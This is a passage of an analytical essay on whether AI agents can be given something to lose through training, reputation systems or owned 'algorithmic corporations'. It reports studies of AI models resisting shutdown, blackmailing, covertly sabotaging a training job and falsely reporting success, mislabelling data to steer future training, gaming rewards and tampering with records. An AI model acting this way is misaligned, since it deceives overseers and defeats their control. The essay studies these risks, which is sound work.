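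Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about Anthropic's training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes of Kutasov and colleagues are therefore better evidence of what carefully chosen training can do than of what a model would learn from ordinary work.

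Corrections of specific faults have a better record. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults in a test that the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults, whereas Lindsey was writing about a model's character, which has to guide it in situations that nobody has thought to test.

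What a model learns from an experience also depends on what it learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they should have, and then gave them identical further training. The models generalised from this further training to different values. Two models could likewise handle the same invoices and receive the same corrections from the same auditor, but one might learn that spending limits matter while the other learned only that this firm is strict about suppliers.

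### A habit without a stake

Weight updates can change a model gradually, and the change can outlast the surroundings that caused it. A frozen model lacks both properties, but neither gives a model anything to lose. In the marriage example, a man offends when $G > p \times S$. Training can reduce $G$, the attraction of breaking the rule, so that the model behaves well even if $S$, its stake, is zero. This good behavior is a habit rather than a social bond. Similarly, a clerk who has asked for a manager's consent every day for years may keep asking without thinking about what he would lose if he stopped.

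A stake can also cover more situations than a learned habit. A man who would lose his marriage if he went to prison has a reason to avoid burglary, fraud and any other offence that could send him there. Without further learning, that reason extends even to kinds of offence he has never been tempted to commit. A model's habit of asking for consent to pay invoices may not extend to booking travel, and the findings of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that developers can't assume it will.

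In reinforcement learning, misconduct lowers the reward, which is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. This is a weak reason to say that the model has something to lose, because the model doesn't keep a balance of past rewards that a violation could reduce. A penalty can change the model's later behaviour even if the model didn't expect it.

A capable model might still treat further training or shutdown as a loss, since either could stop it from pursuing its current goals. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that chose blackmail after reasoning that decommissioning would permanently end its ability to serve its assigned goal. After the training on ethical advice, a model in the same scenario reasoned that the company's decision was legitimate and that its own goals did not justify blackmail. These explanations may not reveal what determined the models' choices.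 But if they are accurate, the model's apparent stake in pursuing its goal encouraged the blackmail, and training improved its behaviour by making it less willing to protect that stake.

A closer human comparison is *socialization*, how people, especially children, absorb the values and customs of those around them. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose building it into training from the beginning. They would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I", who learns from teachers and relatives and moves from simple lessons to difficult ones. A passage on forestry, for example, could become a conversation with a grandfather who also teaches care for the land. They expect values learned together with skills to be harder to remove than values that developers add later, though they offer no experiment to test this.

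Their proposal concerns a model's upbringing, whereas Sampson and Laub wanted to explain how adults could change after a bad one. Continual learning falls between the two because it happens after release but uses the same kind of training as before. It fits Warr's view of marriage better than the investment account. If marriage reduces crime mainly because a man stops learning from delinquent friends, then what he learns matters more than what he has to lose. A model that learns from its users is similar in that the people it interacts with shape its behavior.

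### Relapse in bad surroundings

A model that learns from experience can pick up bad practices as well as good ones. If it works at a firm where everyone ignores the payment limit, it may, unlike a frozen model, carry that practice into its next position.

A model can learn bad behaviour even when its surroundings aren't malicious. According to daily.dev's summary, Cursor's model learned to produce broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. The scoring system rewarded both behaviours, though users presumably didn't want them. A model retrained on the wholesale firm's records could similarly learn which payments the auditor tends to overlook.

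A simple calculation shows why a long record of good conduct may not protect a learning model. Let $b_t$ be the rate of unauthorised payments in week $t$, and let $e$ be the rate that the surroundings encourage. If each week's training closes a fixed share $\lambda$ of the gap between them, then

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \lambda(e - b_t)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 5 per cent and the model starts at a rate of 30 per cent. In a well-run department, where $e$ is 2 per cent, the rate falls to about 4 per cent after a year. The firm then moves the model to a careless department, where $e$ is 40 per cent. After ten weeks the rate is 18 per cent, and after 25 weeks it is back to 30 per cent.

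If the model had instead spent ten years in the good department, the rate after ten weeks in the bad one would be 17 per cent. The nine extra years change the rate by about one percentage point. On the investment account, however, a man with ten years invested in his marriage has far more to lose than a man with one, and this should help him resist bad company. The calculation assumes that the model learns at a constant speed. Developers could slow its learning as good behaviour accumulated, but the model would then be slower to learn anything else.

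Relapse might be faster than the original learning if the old behaviour was still present underneath the new. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Knowledge is different from a tendency to misbehave, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that a corrected fault has gone.

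Some trained improvements survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model additional reinforcement learning, and the versions that had been trained on the constitution kept their advantage. But the additional training was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it did not test the effect of bad surroundings. The researchers explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

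Unlike a spouse or employer, a developer can mix examples of good conduct into every round of training, test each new version before releasing it, and restore an old copy of the weights if something goes wrong. The tests can still miss a gradual decline if they compare each version only with the one before. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point per version would look like noise, but after 200 versions it would add up to 20 points. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline.

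Developers can also prepare a model for bad surroundings by including them in its training. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to stop at nothing before examples in which the AI still behaved well, and this lowered the rate of misconduct by more. For the wholesale firm, a similar approach would be to train the model on routine invoices and also on good answers to urgent requests from employees who want to skip the manager's consent.

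## Lasting roles, reputation and property for AI agents

Memory and training both let an agent's past affect what it does now, but neither gives it anything to lose. A job can give a former offender a wage, a reference and an employer's trust, which he risks losing if he returns to crime. Some AI agents now hold positions for months, which raises the question of whether such a position could give an agent something to lose.

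*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions Project Vend, in which an AI agent runs a profitable shop inside an office, and OpenClaw, software that gives an agent broad permissions and tools for personal use. These permissions can include standing access to the owner's files and accounts.

These roles look like jobs in some ways. The agent has duties, its owner can check the work, and its notes carry over between days. If the wholesale firm's agent had earned a higher payment limit, it would also have a privilege to lose. But the firm is the one that benefits from the higher limit, because its invoices clear faster, whereas a man who loses his job loses money he would have spent on himself.

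Customers who have never dealt with an agent must rely on its reputation, so a good record in one firm's files is not enough. Reputation is also the most obvious thing an agent could carry from one employer to the next and lose through misconduct.

### Reputation as a feedback loop

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes how reputation works among people. Customers rate what a seller does, the ratings accumulate under his name, and the record determines how much business he gets next. A bad record is therefore a punishment for the seller as well as information for customers. An Uber driver whose rating falls below the company's threshold can lose access to the platform, and knowing this gives him a reason to behave well today.

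This only works if news travels. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund about groups in which people help those who have helped others. Cooperation can last only if

$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

where $q$ is the probability of knowing the other person's reputation, $c$ is the cost of helping and $b$ is the benefit to the person who receives help. If help costs 1 and is worth 4, people must know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time. Gossip raises $q$ by carrying news of a cheat to people who were not there.

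### Eight preconditions, and why AI agents may fail them

Hu and colleagues draw on biology, game theory and economics to list eight conditions necessary for reputation, and argue that AI agents undermine all of them.

| Precondition | What it requires | What undermines it in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The ratings belong to whoever is acting now | An operator can replace the model behind a name |
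| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts later conduct | A new prompt or persona can change the conduct |
| Iteration | The same parties meet repeatedly | The same name may bring a different system each time |
| Memory | The agent and the community both keep records | An operator can wipe or edit the agent's notes |
| Observability | Others can find out what the agent did | The agent may behave differently under evaluation |
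| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts, and so changes later conduct | Frozen weights do not change after a penalty |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | A fresh copy takes seconds to create |
| Social learning | Others see the consequences and adjust | Each agent works within its own context |

ERC-8004, a registry proposed in 2025 for agents that trade through the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates the problem of identity. It attaches an agent's public ratings to a digital wallet. An operator can replace the software that controls the wallet and keep the ratings. An operator with bad ratings can start again under a new name, and a rival can copy a trusted agent and run an altered version.

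Hu and colleagues compare this to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which distinct personality states alternate and memories have gaps. The score is attached to one name, although different personalities may have run up the debts. They consider AI agents a harder case because the person at least has one body.

An agent can also earn a reputation faster than any person could. It might complete thousands of small, honest transactions within hours and then cheat on a large one. Its record up to that point would be accurate but would give little evidence of how it behaves when it has a lot to gain.

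#### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest for the open internet, where strangers cannot see what is behind a name. But the wholesale firm can choose one version of a model, keep the logs itself and refuse to let a second agent start with a clean record. It can also arrange a kind of social learning, since the supplier experiment by Okamoto and colleagues showed that a model can respond to somebody else's punishment when the software puts news of it in the model's context.

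Some developers already retrain deployed models on what users do, so Hu and colleagues go too far in regarding frozen weights as a fundamental feature of these systems rather than a design choice. They reply that continual learning might make agents somewhat sensitive to sanctions, but would also make past conduct a worse guide to future conduct.

Their proposed remedy, *configuration binding*, would fix part of the identity problem. It uses cryptography to tie an agent's name to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory, and any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. But it is hard to decide what should count as a change. If every new note counted, an agent with persistent memory would lose its reputation each time it saved one. Cursor retrains its coding model so often that a reputation tied to the model's weights would rarely last a working day.

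Sensitivity to sanctions is harder to engineer. Hu and colleagues think exclusion has to hurt, and cite research in which social exclusion activated a brain region also involved in physical pain. Corporations are an awkward case for this view because they protect their reputations despite having no bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that people bear a corporation's losses, since shareholders lose money and executives may face prosecution.

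Reputation could work the same way for AI agents, with an operator who bears the loss and therefore supervises the agent carefully. The operator, rather than the agent, would then have the stake. Hu and colleagues accept that this works while every agent has an identifiable operator, but they expect it to fail as agents create other agents or keep running after their owners have abandoned them.

### What a new name costs

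Suppose an agent sells bookkeeping services online and earns €1,000 a month under an established name. A new name would earn €200 in its first month, €400 in the second, €600 in the third, €800 in the fourth and €1,000 from then on. Registering it costs €100. What the agent or its operator would lose by ruining the old name is

$$S = V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}} + k$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is future earnings under the old name, $V_{\text{new}}$ is future earnings under a new one, and $k$ is the cost of registering it. Over the next five years, the old name would earn €60,000 and a new one €58,000. The stake is therefore only €2,100, and a fraud that brings in €5,000 pays even if everybody finds out about it.

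If the market could exclude the operator permanently, $V_{\text{new}}$ and $k$ would both be zero and the stake would be €60,000. The smaller figure does not depend on the length of the record. After ten years of honest work, the old name still earns €1,000 a month and a new one still catches up in the fifth month. Unlike a ten-year marriage, the record can be replaced in four months, so the stake is the same as after one year.

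Customers can make starting again more expensive by distrusting newcomers. If they gave every new name half the usual business for two years, starting again would cost €12,000 plus the registration fee. Honest newcomers would bear the same cost. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when new names are free, no arrangement does better than making all newcomers pay dues of this kind.

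### When a good name makes cheating more tempting

The bookkeeping example assumes a fixed gain from fraud, but people entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this with an agent that, in each period, either serves its customers and earns a fee, or takes part of what they entrusted to it and restarts from a damaged position.

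The agent's average rating and the amount of evidence behind it determine how much business the agent attracts. The amount of evidence matters because five stars from three customers mean less than five stars from three thousand. Let $v$ be the value of the business, $f$ the share that the agent earns as a fee and $\theta$ the share that it could steal. The agent has a discount factor $\beta$, so a euro in the next period is worth $\beta$ euros to it now.

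In the simplest case, reputations change extremely slowly and the agent pays no deposit. The fee, repeated forever, is then worth $fv/(1-\beta)$, while cheating brings in $\theta v$ at once. A better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

Gatta and colleagues' simulations mostly use a fee of 6 per cent and a stealable share of 70 per cent. With these figures, an agent that handles €10,000 per period can earn €600 honestly or steal €7,000. The table leaves out what the agent could earn after starting again, which does not depend on its old reputation.

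| Discount factor | Business per period | Value of honest fees | Value of theft | Theft minus honest fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | €10,000 | €6,000 | €7,000 | €1,000 |
| 0.90 | €20,000 | €12,000 | €14,000 | €2,000 |
| 0.95 | €10,000 | €12,000 | €7,000 | −€5,000 |
| 0.95 | €20,000 | €24,000 | €14,000 | −€10,000 |

Doubling the business doubles the advantage of theft for the less patient agent and the advantage of honesty for the more patient one. The investment account of marriage covers only the second case, in which a man with more to lose takes more care. A job can have either effect, because an employer who trusts a man with the money gives him both a position to lose and something to steal.

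One result of the simulations seems to contradict the bookkeeping example. Cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the cheater had to start under a new name than when it kept its old name with a lower rating, because the old name's long record still attracted some business. The danger is therefore how quickly business returns after misconduct, rather than new names as such.

A market can also demand a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. With $\beta$ at 0.9 and reputations that changed slowly, cheating eventually became unprofitable in every situation as the deposit rose towards 30 per cent of the business. But deposits tie up money, and in the model, agents that stay honest put less effort into their work as the deposit rises.

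The model covers any agent that maximises its discounted earnings, and Gatta and colleagues did not test language models. Whether an AI agent has anything like $\beta$ is an open question. A frozen AI model that has to clear today's invoices may give no weight to next year's business unless its instructions tell it to. The operator who collects the fees fits the model better.

### Reputation and gossip among model agents

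The evidence from language models themselves is limited. RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of AI agents, tracks reputation at two levels and lets the network of ties between agents change. According to Hu and colleagues, it succeeds because its agents keep their identities and configurations and nobody tries to manipulate the ratings. They take this as evidence that reputation works when its preconditions hold, but they think those preconditions rarely hold on the open internet.

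They also cite experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The models' choices depended on how the prompt described the game, and they did not develop stable strategies from experience. In separate tests of whether agents keep a stable identity, the identifiability score was 0.0.

A group of agents can cooperate better with a reputation system even if no agent cares about its own reputation. The others may stop dealing with agents that cheat, just as a shop loses fewer goods after it bans its regular thieves, whether or not the thieves mind. Only a change in an agent's own behavior would suggest that it has a stake in its reputation.

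Researchers could separate these two effects by showing some agents their own ratings and what depends on them, while showing other agents' ratings only to their partners. If both groups behaved equally well, the improvement would come from the partners' choices. They could also replace the model behind one name halfway through and measure how long gossip about the old model kept protecting the new one.

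### Giving agents property

*How to Count AIs* proposes a more ambitious way to give AI agents something to lose. Its *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, is a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold money, buy computing power, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A public registry would link it to its human owners.

The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if a digital key had authorised it. The AI manager that holds the key could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. If an agent misused its permission, the A-corp would pay, so the manager would have a reason to choose and monitor its subordinates carefully.

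This would restrain the agents, the argument goes, because an agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and cannot run at all without computing power. If a court takes €20,000 from an A-corp, the goals of the agents running it become harder to reach. A capable agent that foresees this will avoid the offence, whether or not it can feel the loss.

In an A-corp, punishing one copy of an agent also affects the others, because a fine comes out of the money that all the copies depend on. Wiping one copy's memory doesn't have this effect. Nobody has to decide whether the agent is the weights, a single conversation or the whole group of copies.

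*How to Count AIs* predicts that if a manager gives its key to agents with different goals, they will spend the A-corp's money on those goals and bankrupt it. The A-corps that survive competition should therefore behave as if each had one stable set of goals. Hu and colleagues call the proposal constructive, but add that it restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable for its reputation.

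#### What the proposal assumes

The prospect of losing property can restrain an agent only if the agent has a goal that the property would later serve. Suppose the wholesale firm's agent is instructed only to clear this afternoon's invoices. A fine next month cannot interfere with that goal, because by then the agent will have achieved it or failed. The resource argument works for an agent with a longer-term goal, such as keeping a warehouse in stock for years.

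An operator can write a long-term goal into the standing context, and the agent may then protect the A-corp's money on every call. But it would be acting like the models in the supplier experiment, which avoided a fine for their employer. The lasting goal would come from the prompt, so deleting a sentence from it could remove the restraint even though the A-corp still had all its property.

The agent must also treat the A-corp's losses as its own, or at least as obstacles to its goals. *How to Count AIs* discusses tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. What a model protects can evidently depend on how a prompt describes the threat, so it is risky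 to assume that an agent will protect a company's bank balance.

A-corps also have a version of the cheap-name problem. An A-corp with €50,000 cannot pay a fine of €500,000. With an even chance of being caught, its expected loss from its present assets is at most €25,000, so a fraud worth more than that can still be profitable. *How to Count AIs* favours limited liability for the owners, with exceptions for cases such as fraud or too little capital in the A-corp. The cost of registering and funding a replacement would add to the stake, as the registration fee did for the bookkeeper.

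The human owner can also take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it, as *How to Count AIs* acknowledges. The paper suggests that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let the agents spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, the agents' good conduct protects the owner's property rather than their own. Competition would not necessarily favor honest A-corps either, since one that breaks the law without getting caught also keeps its money.

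### Whether a stake would be safe

So far the difficulty has been giving an agent a stake at all, but a stake could also motivate the agent to resist the people in charge of it. The blackmail test that Kutasov and colleagues used comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of this danger by Aengus Lynch and others. Fortune (2025) reported that leading models frequently resorted to blackmail when a fictional company threatened their existence or their goals, and that in an extreme scenario some allowed a fictional person to die. The researchers deliberately left the models few options.

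According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that its models have stopped blackmailing people in these tests, beginning with Claude Haiku 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues showed that a model can pass such a test and still misbehave in situations that look different.

#### An agent with a position to defend

Lynch and colleagues' 2026 follow-up includes a simulation that resembles a job more closely. According to the system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a Google DeepMind project, had worked there for two months and had become the team's technical lead in practice. The team wanted to remove the internal patterns that let a model report on itself. In stored messages, Gemini had objected that the model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent, and the project leader had then restricted where Gemini could post.

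In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the others would restart it. It secretly replaced the approved data with zeros, so the training ran normally but removed nothing, and reported that the job had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project leader asked specific questions.

Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models did not do so in any of their 200 runs. Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or blocked the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team each time.

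These rates do not rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produced misconduct and developed this one mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output also included the possibility that it was in an evaluation. The results do not establish that the role caused the sabotage, because the published comparison has no version in which a newly installed agent faced the same decision. The two months of work existed only in the prompt and the stored messages, so adding that version would show whether a longer history makes an agent more cooperative or more inclined to defend its position.

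In one real incident, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. An agent that works in public can threaten a person's reputation even if it has no reputation of its own.

#### Protecting future models

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests that a model may act to protect something even when it has no role, memory or property. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every case, the other AI was a Claude model that had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt said that the developer would use examples with this label to train future models not to behave that way.

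Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of its judgments. When the researchers instead told it in the prompt that the developer would train against examples labelled "compliant", the figure fell to 3.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1 per cent of judgments under the original prompt, but the researchers had chosen cases involving values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

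In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the training as a change to future versions of itself, while elsewhere it mentioned only the harm that more obedient models might do. In both cases, it acted to influence how later models would behave. A legal penalty that took money from an A-corp would not directly threaten this goal.

#### What separates conformity from resistance

The earlier formula assumed that a man who obeys the law keeps his stake. To cover cases where this is not so, let $p_0$ be the chance that an agent loses its stake if it follows the rule, and $p_1$ the chance that it loses the stake if it breaks the rule. The agent breaks the rule when

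$$G > (p_1 - p_0)\,S$$

If $p_0$ is zero, this is the original formula. The table uses invented probabilities and a stake of 100.

| Situation | Chance of loss if it follows the rule | Chance of loss if it breaks the rule | Extra expected loss from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation would cost the agent its higher payment limit | 0.05 | 0.50 | 45 |
| The firm will replace the agent tonight unless it interferes | 1.00 | 0.60 | −40 |
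| The agent has made an illicit payment and must report it | 0.80 | 0.30 | −50 |

The same stake can lead an agent to conform or resist, depending on whether good conduct protects the stake. With the payment limit, the stake restrains the agent, and a larger stake would restrain it more. Under the threat of replacement, the agent loses everything if it behaves well, so the stake gives it a reason to interfere even if it gains nothing else.

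The illicit payment is a harder problem because it can follow from the situation in the first row. A stake that discourages a first violation also discourages admitting one, so an agent with more to lose has more reason to hide its mistakes. People behave this way too, but an agent with access to the logs may find it easier than a person would to conceal what it did.

An operator can change these numbers. If the agent cannot prevent its replacement, both probabilities in the second row are 1 and the stake has no effect. The operator can also make replacement less of a loss. *How to Count AIs* notes that Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because of the risk that models will try to avoid shutdown, but adds that this helps only if the weights are what the agent wants to preserve. A firm can also promise that an agent which makes a mistake will keep its permissions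 if it reports the violation promptly. In Ozer and Nti's coding experiments, cheating stopped when the instructions made it acceptable to report failure honestly.

Training can also reduce $S$, as it seems to have done when Kutasov and colleagues made a model less willing to protect its own goals. But a social bond based on a stake only works if the agent minds losing something. A developer who, for good reasons, trains an agent not to mind being replaced may also make it indifferent to losing its job for misconduct.

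#### When the employer is the offender

A job restrains a man from crime partly because most employers do not want to employ criminals. But an employer who wants a crime committed can use the man's dependence on the job to get him to commit it. Lynch and colleagues simulated a company founder who was closing his start-up and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. An AI agent worked on his laptop and had access to the company's records.

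DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 instead used the founder's laptop to warn the investors. There is no sign that the agents helped him in order to keep their positions, but a stake in the role would have given them another reason to help. A bond to an employer is therefore safer when somebody else can detect and punish the employer's offences.

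#### Good conduct as preparation

AI safety researchers worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals. Gatta and colleagues' impatient agent is similar because it builds a reputation that later makes theft more profitable. Property in an A-corp gives agents something to lose, but it also adds to the danger by giving them resources.

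*How to Count AIs* replies that misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, and that the legal system can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets. Agents with a lawful way to accumulate assets would also gain less from breaking away, and other A-corps that benefit from trade would have reasons to help stop any agent that did. This is plausible as long as the courts and the other A-corps are stronger than that agent. These safeguards protect less well if an agent can do more damage in a single act than its assets could compensate for.

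Hu and colleagues propose monitoring agents continuously and having software restrict or stop them as soon as they depart from what they are supposed to do. This would avoid the problem because it doesn't rely on the agent having a stake. The wholesale firm can combine such controls with a lasting role. If the firm lowers the agent's payment limit after a violation, the agent can do less damage even if it has no stake in keeping the higher limit.
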